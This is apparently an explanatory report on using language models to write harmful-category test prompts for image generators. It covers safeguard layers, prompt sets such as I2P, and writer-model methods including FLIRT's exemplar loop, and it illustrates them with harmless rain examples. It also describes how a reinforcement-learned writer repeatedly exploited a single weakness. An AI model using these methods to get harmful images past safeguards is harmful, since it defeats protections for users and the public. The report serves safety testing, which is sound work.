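# Using language models to write harmful-category prompts for testing image generators

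## Image generators, their safeguards and the prompts that test them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Such models reached a wide public in 2022, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people generate 4 billion images a week across the company's products. Some users ask for pictures that most services forbid, such as sexual images, gore or hateful propaganda, so companies add safeguards around the models. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make these safeguards fail so that developers can find and close the gaps.

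Red-teaming an image generator requires many prompts that ask for forbidden content. Writing them by hand is slow, and since about 2022 testers have used language models to write many of them. In this report, the writer model is the language model that produces the prompts, and the target is the image generator under test together with whichever safeguards are switched on.

### The path of one request

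Image services usually run a user's request through a prompt filter before generating an image. Some filters only match words against a list, while others are language models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a September 2026 product followed by version 2.6 in November, describes two such checks that run in sequence. First, a language model compares the request with the company's policy and refuses it if the two conflict. Then a separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt, checks the text and any uploaded pictures and can stop the generation.

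A request that gets through may still fail because developers can deliberately make the generator bad at drawing certain things. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, survey methods that include removing harmful pictures from the training data, fine-tuning the model for safety afterwards, and trying to erase a single concept, such as nudity, from a finished model. Other safeguards work during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. *InGuard* (2026) describes one that scores the numerical form of the prompt, alters it if it looks risky, and then checks a rough estimate of the picture before the picture is complete. On five open-weight generators it reached a safety rate of about 98 percent, at least as high as that of an external guardrail, and it disturbed harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5 percent less. *SPOT* (2026)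 instead uses a language model to replace the unsafe words in the user's prompt, and the generator draws the edited version.

The last safeguard is the image checker, a classifier that inspects the finished picture. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *UnsafeBench* that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, has one built around 20 sensitive concepts. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the monitor that reads the prompt also checks the output, and the user never sees a picture it flags as breaking policy.

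Adding more layers of safeguards catches more violating output but also increases over-refusal, the blocking of acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports both effects in a test built from thousands of conversations in which outside red-teamers had tried to get past the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system produced violating output in 4.5 percent of cases and refused 5.9 percent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9 percent and over-refusal rose to 14.4 percent.

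A test can cover any one of these parts or the whole chain, and the results measure different things. Qu and colleagues tested only image checkers. They labelled some 10,000 existing pictures as safe or unsafe and compared the classifiers' verdicts with their own. Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the external filters, so their results show what the generators produce without them. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a generator behind two text classifiers and an image checker, and counted an alarm from any of them as a block. It reports a toxic bypass rate, the share of test prompts that pass every filter and yield an image judged harmful.

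OpenAI ran one set of adversarial prompts against its entire system and sorted the results by where they ended up. For the larger set of categories taken together, one of the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models answered 77.0 percent of the prompts with a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to a violating picture that the user would have seen. The split by category is more telling:

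| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |

The figures in the last column are nearly the same across categories, but for different reasons. Blocking accounts for nearly all the protection against sexual images, while most prompts in the hate category produce an image that the automated scoring counts as harmless. The generator may have left out the hateful element, or the scoring may have missed it. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

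Testers outside the company see less of this. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates refusals by the surrounding system, which returns an error or nothing, from refusals by the model, which declines in words. In its tests of image generation with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, every refusal came from the surrounding system. An error message does not show whether a prompt filter or an image checker caused the refusal. Outsiders also cannot inspect images the service withholds, so they do not know whether the block was necessary.

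### Nudity, violence and hate as test categories

Wang and colleagues sort their prompts into nudity, violence and hate, and other test sets use the same categories or similar ones. The definitions come mostly from companies' content policies, and they differ more than a reader would expect from the labels.

In test sets, "nudity" tends to mean sexual imagery in general. Microsoft's content filter for customers puts nudity in a wider sexual category and grades images at four levels: safe for non-sexual nudity, low for nudity in artwork, medium for erotic material and high for explicit material. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a policy that labels non-sexual nudity separately and forbids it, even in artistic and editorial pictures. A painted nude breaks that policy but passes Microsoft's filter unless the customer has chosen to flag low-severity content.

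Violence covers a similarly wide range. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image checker, defines it to include torture, combat scenes, fist fights, injured people and even people planning an attack. Microsoft rates a weapon on display as low, a crime scene as medium and graphic injury as high, and treats surgical scars and hunting as safe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues wrote prompts for gore, at the high end of that scale. A success rate for "violence" from a set made up mostly of fights and combat scenes therefore cannot be compared with a success rate for gore.

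Qu and colleagues define hate using the wording of the content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. The definition covers hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, comparisons of groups with animals or objects, and other expressions of hatred based on identity. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, does not count satire of ideas as hateful, nor offensive content that doesn't attack anyone for their religion, ethnicity, sex, disability or similar characteristics. *SafeVision* uses a broader definition that includes the bullying of a single person, which the DALL·E policy classes as harassment.

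Exposed skin and blood are visible in an image, but whether the image is hateful often depends on how it uses a symbol. On Microsoft's scale, the same extremist symbol can be rated low, medium or high depending on the sentiment around it, and historical or journalistic images that express no sentiment count as safe. Policies also differ in what they allow. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and an offensive picture that most of the policies flag is acceptable under the most permissive one, which acts only on explicit incitement to violence or harassment.

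People who rate images have the same problem. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had at least four people rate each of 1,500 generated pictures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, but only 0.61 for hate speech. The paper attributes the lower agreement on hate speech to cultural context and coded symbols. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more mixed panel might well have agreed less.

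Classifiers show a similar gap. Qu and colleagues scored image classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that were unsafe with the share of unsafe images that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual images and below 0.6 for hate. GPT-4V, the best of the models tested, missed neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Those classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones are surely better, but *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* still reports that models that read images and text together tend to overlook context and irony in hateful memes.

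Memes show why a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an image is harmful, may need more than the image. The annotation rules of *AHA-Memes* point out that the same caption can be harmless over one picture and hateful over another. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) notes that on the Hateful Memes Challenge, a standard benchmark, models given only the text or only the picture did substantially worse than models given both. This evidence applies only partly to image generators, since many generated pictures have no caption, but the judge may have the prompt instead. The judge in *SPOT* relies mainly on the image and consults the prompt when the image is ambiguous. The prompt helps establish intent, but people who come across the picture later will not have it, so such a judge may call a picture hateful when they would not.

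### Seeds, exemplars and three things called rewriting

A writer model starts from a text called the seed prompt, which can be harmless or already harmful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used captions of news photographs as seeds because real captions bring in a variety of people and events that a model inventing freely might not, and because each original caption can be used to make a harmless picture to compare with the harmful one. Raters judged more than 96 percent of the pictures made from the original captions to be safe in every category.

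An exemplar is a sample prompt that the tester gives the writer model as a pattern for its output. Few-shot prompting means putting a few exemplars into a language model's input to steer what it writes. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning lastingly changes them by training on many examples. The same model will write something else when given other exemplars, so the tester's choice strongly influences the resulting prompts. One text can be both seed and exemplar, as when the tester supplies a single harmful prompt and asks for another of its kind.

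Papers use the word "rewriting" for three operations, which differ in what they do to a prompt's meaning. A harmless category such as rain illustrates the difference as well as any other.

In category transfer, the writer model takes a text from outside the category and rewrites its scene to fit the category. From the seed "A man reads a newspaper on a park bench", it might produce "A man on a park bench holds a sodden newspaper over his head in a downpour", which keeps the man, the bench and the newspaper but adds rain. Giakoumoglou and colleagues did this with their news captions.

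In exemplar-based generation, the writer model takes a prompt that already belongs to the category and writes a new one that shares only that category. Given "Heavy rain falls on a fishing harbour at dusk", it might return "Commuters with umbrellas cross a shining street in a drizzle", which keeps the rain but drops the harbour and the dusk. Wang and colleagues call their version "rewriting", but their training data pair each harmful seed with other prompts drawn at random from the same category, so the two texts need not describe the same scene.

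A paraphrase describes the same scene in different words. The harbour prompt becomes "At nightfall a downpour drenches the port where the fishing boats lie".

A tester who confuses paraphrasing, exemplar-based generation and category transfer will misread the results. A thousand paraphrases of the harbour prompt test whether a safeguard holds up when the wording changes, but they cover only one scene, and a filter that handles harbours could still fail on streets. Exemplar-based prompts may cover many scenes, but they don't show whether a blocked prompt would still be blocked if it were reworded. Category transfer gives the tester a matched harmless prompt for each harmful one, which makes it possible to check whether a filter reacts to the rain or only to the man on the bench. In practice the methods can overlap. A writer model asked to invent a new scene may return the old one in slightly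 different words, leaving the set less varied than its size suggests.

### Developers, outside evaluators and attackers

Developers use these prompts before and after a release. OpenAI designed the ones in its system card to provoke violations, and cautions that the results do not measure how often such requests occur in ordinary use. Developers can also train on the prompts that get through, and Wang and colleagues argue that a wide range of them is more useful for improving the filters. Outside evaluators use the prompts to compare products from different companies, or to check what a company reports about its own product. Lee and colleagues had a language model draft 6,802 test cases, which human experts then screened, and ran them on 15 models that accept and produce both text and images.

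Attackers aim to obtain harmful images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues assume an attacker who has a home computer and a freely available language model but no special expertise. Such a person can run an open image generator with its external filters turned off, so the prompt filter and the image checker protect only the services that keep them on.

Developers and attackers can use the same prompts. A prompt that produces a forbidden image shows a developer a fault to fix, but an attacker can use it to make such images until the fault is fixed. *PolicyShiftGuard (2026)*, which presents a benchmark for image guardrails, lists probing moderation boundaries among the possible misuses of its data. The data therefore comes with content warnings and terms of acceptable use. Qu and colleagues are stricter and share their images only on request and for research. Lee and colleagues released their data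 publicly, so anyone can repeat the test or use the prompts for other purposes.

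## 2022 to 2023: from collected prompts to prompts written by a language model

Researchers built the first large test sets for image generators mostly from text that people had written for their own purposes, collected from a gallery of generated pictures and a message board. In February 2022, before these sets existed, a team at the AI company DeepMind had shown that a language model could write tests for a chatbot. By 2023, researchers were also using language models to write prompts for image generators.

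### I2P, a set of prompts by real users

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced a prompt set called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. The team first tried RealToxicityPrompts, an existing set for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Stable Diffusion often produced pictures of random letters from those prompts, because the sentences do not describe anything visible. The team then took prompts from Lexica, a website that stored pictures people had made with Stable Diffusion and their prompts.

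The team searched Lexica in September and October 2022 with 26 keywords and phrases for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each search, it took the prompts of the top 250 pictures. Lexica used CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in a shared numerical form, to rank pictures by how closely they matched the search term. A search for "rain" would therefore also return rainy pictures whose prompts never mention rain. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

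This way of searching helps explain why so few of the prompts look harmful. The Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5 percent of them toxic. Yet when the team generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and no safeguards, 39 percent of the pictures counted as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images.

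A picture counted as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The first, Q16, detects inappropriate content in general and was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. Those pictures included little nudity, so Schramowski and colleagues added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted only exposed genitalia. They put Q16's false alarm rate at roughly 9 percent, so the true share of inappropriate pictures was probably somewhat below 39 percent.

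I2P was useful from the start for comparing model versions. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had filtered sexual material out of its training data, and its rate for sexual prompts was 29 percent, compared with 35 percent for version 1.4. Across all seven categories, however, the rate was 40 percent for the newer model and 39 percent for the older one. A test limited to nudity would have shown an improvement, but not that the other categories had failed to improve.

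### Unsafe Diffusion and its classifier

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used four prompt sets from different sources to measure how often four openly available generators produced unsafe pictures. The group later built *UnsafeBench*.

One set came from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for toxic and racist posts. Forum posts make poor image prompts, so the group filtered 13 million of them in three steps. It kept 59,409 sentences with the grammatical structure of a photo caption, then the 2,470 that the Perspective API scored as severely toxic, then the 500 whose Stable Diffusion pictures best matched the text. The group collected another 404 prompts by searching Lexica with 66 keywords.

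For the Template set, the group wrote one sentence with a gap and filled the gap with 30 phrases. A harmless equivalent would be "a detailed painting of a town in ...", completed with phrases such as "a thunderstorm" or "a drizzle". As a control, the group added 500 captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Each model generated three images per prompt, for a total of 17,208.

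| Prompt set | Prompts | Toxic as text | Unsafe pictures, all four models | Unsafe pictures, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 500 | 100% | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1% | 27.7% | 39.3% |
| Template | 30 | 3% | 50.6% | 68.9% |
| COCO captions | 500 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Of the three harmful sets, the one with the most toxic wording produced the fewest unsafe pictures, perhaps because an insult can be vile without describing a scene. The templates each name a visible subject, which probably explains their high rate of unsafe pictures, but the 30 prompts differ in only one phrase, so they cover very little. The paper's overall figure of 14.56 percent averages all four sets, and more than a third of the pictures came from the harmless captions, so the same models would have scored quite differently with a different mix of prompts.

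The group also needed a classifier that could distinguish between kinds of unsafe pictures, since most existing ones only separated safe from unsafe or detected a single category. It clustered 4,840 pictures that Q16 had flagged, examined samples by hand, and settled on five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. Three of the researchers then labelled 800 pictures, 200 from each prompt set, and used the majority label for each. This gave 580 safe pictures and only 35 hateful ones. Agreement between the three was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, lower than the 0.61 that Giakoumoglou and colleagues later found for hate speech alone.

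The resulting Multi-headed Safety Classifier uses CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Five small neural networks, the "heads", take those numbers as input, and each predicts whether the picture belongs to one category. A picture counts as unsafe if any head flags it. Training adjusts only the heads, so the method can work with a few hundred labelled pictures.

The group trained the heads on 60 percent of the labelled pictures and tested them on the rest:

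| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own image checker | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Q16 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Q16, trained further on the group's labels | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Multi-headed Safety Classifier | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed unsafe pictures. The new classifier did much better than the two existing ones, but Q16 did nearly as well after it was trained on the same labels. Most of the gain therefore came from the labelled pictures, and the five heads mainly let the classifier name the category. The test portion would have held about 14 hateful pictures, too few to show how well the hate head works.

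About half of the pictures that Q16 flagged as unsafe in this comparison were false alarms. This suggests many more errors than Schramowski and colleagues had estimated, although the two groups also defined "unsafe" differently. Rates based on Q16, including those for I2P, are best used to compare models that were all scored with Q16.

### Four ways to make a language model write tests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A writer model, also Gopher, produced a question, the chatbot answered it, and a classifier estimated the probability, *r*, that the answer was offensive. The team compared four ways of generating questions with the writer model.

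In zero-shot generation, the writer model gets a short instruction and no examples. The team used this method to generate 500,000 different questions, none of them written by hand. Only 3.7 percent led to an offensive answer, but that was still 18,444 failures.

The few-shot method reused those questions as exemplars. Before each new question, the team drew five old ones at random and put them into the writer model's input. They weighted the draw towards questions that had worked, giving each question a weight proportional to e^(*r*/*T*), with *T* set to 0.1. A question with *r* = 1 had about 22,000 times the weight of one with *r* = 0. Because the exemplars changed from one question to the next, the output was less likely to copy any one pattern.

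For supervised learning, the team fine-tuned the writer model on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive answers, stopping after one pass through the data to preserve variety.

Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model. The model wrote questions and received a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1, and training made highly rewarded questions more likely. Because a model trained this way can end up repeating one successful question, the team added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. Training minimised α × penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss, so a smaller α gave the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

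The team measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how closely each question's wording matches that of 1,000 others. A higher score means more repetition. The team also counted how many of the three-word sequences in the questions were unique.

| Method | Offensive answers | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
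| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Questions by paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Few-shot generation doubled the rate of offensive answers with little loss of variety in the questions. Supervised learning raised the rate by one more percentage point but made the questions more repetitive. With reinforcement learning the rate reached 42.3 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model repeatedly exploited one weakness, so the high rate is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the chatbot had.

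The team repeated the few-shot method with a smaller writer model of 7 billion parameters and varied *T*. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.001, which more strongly favored exemplars that had succeeded, raised the rate of offensive answers from 5.4 to 13.4 percent. The questions became hardly more repetitive, with Self-BLEU rising only from 33.1 to 33.7. But the share of questions that the classifier rated offensive rose from 6.8 to 36.1 percent, about the same as for the human testers.

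Later work extended both approaches. FLIRT (2023) repeatedly replaces the exemplars during testing, based on a classifier's scores. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) builds on the reinforcement-learning version and uses exploration strategies to make the questions more varied.

Perez and colleagues recommended using their method alongside human testers. Because of its biases, the language model writes about some topics more often than others, and the classifier can miss offensive answers. Even if no question in the test leads to an offensive answer, the chatbot may still fail on kinds of questions that the model seldom writes.

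### From offensive answers to harmful pictures

The three-step procedure carries over to image generators, with a picture in place of the answer and an image classifier as the judge. The criteria for a good test change more. In the zero-shot experiment, about five in six offensive answers followed questions that were not offensive, so the harm came from the chatbot. Testers of image generators usually want to know whether the system will draw something forbidden when a user asks for it, so the writer model has to write that request.

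That request must also describe a scene, and classifier scores may not reveal when it doesn't. This happened with RealToxicityPrompts, whose toxic prompts produced inappropriate pictures 40 percent of the time according to Q16 and NudeNet, almost the same as I2P. Schramowski and colleagues rejected those prompts only because they looked at the pictures and saw letters.

A tester also cannot screen prompts by how toxic they sound. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes an open project in which people wrote prompts to expose harms in image generators. The Perspective API marked 0.26 percent of the submitted prompts as unsafe, while human raters considered fewer than a third of the submissions safe. Maximising text toxicity would therefore be the wrong objective for a writer model.

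An image generator may also produce few unsafe pictures because it draws badly. Qu and colleagues gave their four generators the names of 20 well-known memes, two of them hateful. Three reproduced none of the memes, and the fourth reproduced four. In the main test, an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures, 7.2 percent, but its pictures also matched the harmful prompts least well. A better version with the same safeguards might have produced more unsafe pictures.

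Perez and colleagues built their writer model and their target on the same language model, an advantage that testers of image generators in 2022 lacked. They expected this to help because a model's questions are likely to cover things it has learned. The writer model for an image generator has usually been trained on different data and may not have learned what the generator can draw. Feedback is also harder to gather for image generators. Half a million chatbot answers are a large but manageable batch of text, but the same number of prompts at ten pictures each, as in I2P, would produce five million pictures.

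The first attempts with images were accordingly small. In a case study, Qu and colleagues had ChatGPT write more descriptive prompts for variants of hateful memes, and they concluded that it could make the images more varied and of higher quality. Another early example, NSFW-200, is a set of 200 prompts written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The prompts are all sexual, and the set is less than a twentieth the size of I2P. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) still used it to test a safeguard and called it widely used. CoPro, a much larger machine-written set, followed NSFW-200.

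### What collected prompts do well, and how far I2P is still used

Collected prompts show how people write to an image generator. Most I2P prompts would pass a filter for toxic words, so the set tests whether the rest of the system handles requests that sound ordinary. The prompts also don't reflect a language model's habits. Anyone can download the set, and because it is fixed, researchers can compare results over several years.

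I2P's gaps come from how Schramowski and colleagues collected its prompts. They used a single search term for hate and several for every other category, and each search returned at most 250 prompts. After using 200 prompts per category to train a safeguard, *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had only 47 hate prompts left for testing, short of its target of 100 per category. Other prompt sets have gaps too. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) pooled prompts from existing sets and found too few about illegal activity because earlier researchers had paid the topic little attention.

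Many of the prompts are also weak tests. If 61 percent of the pictures from an unprotected model count as acceptable, a safeguard gets credit for many pictures that needed no intervention. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* therefore measured how often each source's prompts led to risky pictures. *InGuard* notes that another set, Six-CD, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures come out unsafe. It adds that such sets record which risk a prompt carries and how often it appears, but not how severe it is, and that few include harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones. Without those prompts, a tester cannot measure over-refusal where it is most likely.

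A language model can add prompts to a category that has few, but its prompts do not necessarily produce harmful images more often than collected ones. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran several prompt sets on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards and used Q16 and NudeNet to classify the images. I2P prompts produced harmful images 42.2 percent of the time, Unsafe Diffusion prompts 52.3 percent, and prompts from CoProV2, a machine-written successor to CoPro, 28.2 percent.

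The figure for Unsafe Diffusion also depends heavily on the classifier. In the original study, the Multi-headed Safety Classifier flagged about 29 percent of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the three harmful sets combined. Xiang and colleagues used a slightly later version of the model and may have selected the prompts differently, but Q16's many false alarms probably account for much of the gap between the two figures.

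I2P remains a common benchmark in 2026 safeguard research. *SPOT* uses both I2P and the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, and Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, call I2P's seven categories standard. They replaced the old classifiers with a model that takes both images and text as input. It found harmful content at an average rate of 37.8 percent without a safeguard and 15.9 percent with theirs. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* uses I2P for both training and testing. The training and test prompts don't overlap, but they all come from one website and the same few weeks of searching, so good test results may not carry over to other kinds of prompts.

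Researchers seldom use the whole I2P set, which weakens the case for it as a common benchmark. Park and colleagues tested on 379 of the 4,703 prompts, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* tested on 647. Many of the generators are also old. Xiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Park and colleagues worked mainly with version 1.4, the model on which Schramowski and colleagues first tested I2P in 2022. Using these older models makes it easier to compare safeguards designed to work inside them with earlier methods, but it gives little indication of how a commercial service in 2026, with a newer generator and several filters, would respond to the same prompts.

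## 2023 to 2024: how the examples shown to the language model shape its prompts

Perez and colleagues drew their examples at random from a pool collected beforehand, favouring those that had worked. In 2023 and 2024, researchers testing image generators changed the examples during a test, kept a record of how well each one worked, or trained the writer model on examples in advance. Their writer models found failures more often, but the prompts tended to converge on a single theme.

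### What a writer model takes from its exemplars

The examples shown to a language model determine much that the instruction leaves unspecified. Suppose a tester asks for prompts about rain and shows the model four short captions, each describing a place in a light drizzle. The model will most likely write more captions like them. The examples set the format, length and style of the new prompts, and also their severity, since a model shown only drizzle will seldom write about a flood.

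Experiments on classification explain part of this. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), language models labelled texts after seeing a few labelled examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. The models gained more from seeing the format, the range of possible labels and the kind of text to expect. A model writing prompts assigns no labels, but if it also relies mainly on form, it will copy features of the examples that the tester didn't intend it to copy.

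A language model sometimes copies phrases from the examples it is shown. *BARE* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The base models generally wrote more varied text. Across 500 messages for a set of 20 newsgroup topics, a base version of Llama 3.1 missed one topic, while the instruction-following version missed at least six. The base model was less varied in only one task, where it had repeated phrases from the examples.

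*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) also suggests that examples narrow a model's output. It used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers as it generates text. Steering generally made the text more varied when the model was given no examples, but the gains were smaller and less consistent when it was given some, perhaps because the examples already constrained it. When a model is given only one example, as in a dataset published in 2025, there are no others to offset that example's peculiarities.

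The order of the examples matters too, at least for classification. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters judged film reviews after seeing one negative and one positive example. Its accuracy was 88.5 percent when the negative example came first and 51.3 percent, close to guessing, when the positive one did. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) also found that order alone could make the difference between the best published performance and chance. According to *Order Matters* (2025), recent studies have found that order matters about as much as the choice of examples.

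Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) found in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* that varied examples improved results mainly in mathematics and code, and on queries unlike the examples. Unlike writing test prompts, these tasks all have right answers. The experiments give a tester good reason to vary and shuffle the examples, but they do not show how much this would improve the prompts.

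### FLIRT, a loop that replaces its own exemplars

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, let the results of a test decide which exemplars the writer model saw next. Their main writer model was GPT-Neo, a small open model with 2.7 billion parameters. It started from an instruction and four exemplars written by people, and then repeated four steps 1,000 times:

1. The writer model reads the instruction and the exemplars and writes one new prompt.
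2. The target draws a picture from that prompt.
3. Q16 and NudeNet, the classifiers that Schramowski and colleagues had used for I2P, each estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe.
4. If either classifier flags the picture, an update rule decides whether the new prompt replaces one of the exemplars.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for updating the list of exemplars. "First in, first out" adds each successful prompt to the end of the list and removes the oldest exemplar. After four successes, all four human-written exemplars are gone, and the prompts can drift away from what the tester wanted. "Last in, first out" replaces only the newest exemplar, so three of the original four stay for the whole run and keep the writer model's prompts close to them.

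The scoring rule keeps whichever list scores highest. In the simplest version, an exemplar's score is the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities, and a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring exemplar if it beats it. The general version adds up several objectives:

Score(*X*) = λ₁*O*₁(*X*) + λ₂*O*₂(*X*) + …

Here *X* is the whole list, each *O* measures one objective, and each λ is that objective's weight. One possible objective is variety, which the team computed by summing 1 − similarity over all pairs of exemplars. Because variety depends on the whole list, the program tries the new prompt in each position and compares the results with the unchanged list.

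The last rule combines scoring with "last in, first out". It replaces only the newest exemplar, and only if the score improves, but it forces a replacement after four rounds without one.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four versions of it that used Schramowski and colleagues' safety guidance, at strengths from weak to maximum. For comparison, the team also ran the few-shot method of Perez and colleagues. The table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture and, in brackets, the share of prompts that were unique, both averaged over three sets of starting examples.

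| Method | No safety guidance | Medium guidance | Maximum guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% (40.3%) | 54.7% (66.8%) | 46.7% (47.3%) |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% (94.2%) | 49.8% (96.8%) | 33.3% (97.2%) |
| Scoring | 85.2% (57.1%) | 90.8% (30.8%) | 41.0% (88.8%) |
| Scoring with last in, first out | 69.7% (97.3%) | 56.3% (95.1%) | 34.6% (96.8%) |
| Few-shot method of Perez and colleagues | 33.6% (97.8%) | 23.9% (98.7%) | 14.1% (98.0%) |

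Scoring has the highest success rate in two of the three columns, but a developer who wants to fix faults needs many different prompts that work. With medium guidance, scoring succeeded 908 times in 1,000, but only 308 of its prompts were different, so at most 308 different prompts worked. The combined rule succeeded 563 times, but 951 of its prompts were different, so at least 514 different prompts worked. The few-shot method found between 226 and 239, which may be nearly as many as scoring found.

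How often the prompts repeat also depends on the model that writes them. Against the version with weak guidance, the scoring rule reached a success rate of 86.6 percent with BLOOM, another small open model, but only 3.9 percent of the prompts were unique, or about 39 in 1,000. With Falcon, a model of 7 billion parameters, the same rule and target gave 95.4 percent success and 90.5 percent unique prompts. The team used one starting set for these runs, so part of the difference may be luck.

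Giving variety more weight in the scoring rule made the prompts less repetitive but somewhat less successful. The team also tried an objective that favoured inoffensive wording, and the language model wrote prompts that a toxicity classifier rated harmless but that still led to unsafe pictures.

The classifiers' mistakes affect which prompts the loop favors. Mehrabi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 20 percent of the verdicts, and scoring still had the highest success rate. Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones. If Q16 regularly mistakes some harmless kind of picture for an unsafe one, prompts for that kind of picture will score well every time and fill the list. This is a real possibility because Q16 gave many false alarms when Qu and colleagues tested it.

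### Three rounds about rain

A small example with invented numbers shows how a list collapses. A classifier scores pictures from 0 to 1 for how clearly they show rain, and the tester starts with four varied exemplars:

- "A fishing boat sets out in light rain" (0.55)
- "Commuters with umbrellas wait for a tram" (0.60)
- "Rain runs down a café window" (0.70)
- "A monsoon floods a rice field" (0.80)

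The simple scoring rule then runs for three rounds.

| Round | New prompt | Score | Exemplar it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A monsoon floods a village street" | 0.90 | Fishing boat (0.55) |
| 2 | "Monsoon water fills a market square" | 0.92 | Tram stop (0.60) |
| 3 | "A village road disappears under a monsoon flood" | 0.94 | Café window (0.70) |

All four exemplars now describe monsoon floods, so the writer model will mostly write about floods. A drizzle scene that scored 0.75 could not enter the list, because the weakest exemplar scores 0.80. The test still appears to be going well, because the average score has risen from 0.66 to 0.89. The share of unique prompts is also still 100 percent, because no prompt repeats another word for word.

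"Last in, first out" would have kept three of the original exemplars and changed only the fourth. Adding variety to the score also prevents the collapse. Suppose any two flood prompts have a similarity of 0.9, all other pairs have 0.3, and both objectives have a weight of 1. The original list scores 2.65 for rain and 4.20 for variety, a total of 6.85. Replacing the fishing boat in round 1 would raise the rain score to 3.00 but lower variety to 3.60, for a total of 6.60. Replacing the rice field instead would give 2.75 for rain and 4.20 for variety, a total of 6.95, the highest of the three. The new flood prompt therefore replaces the rice field, and the boat, the tram stop and the café window stay.

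### How much the starting exemplars matter

Mehrabi and colleagues varied how many of the four starting exemplars produced unsafe pictures on their own. When none did, the scoring method still succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, because the loop could build on the first prompt that succeeded by chance. When two did, its success rate exceeded 90 percent. A tester therefore needs only a couple of working exemplars, and poor ones slow the search but don't prevent it from succeeding.

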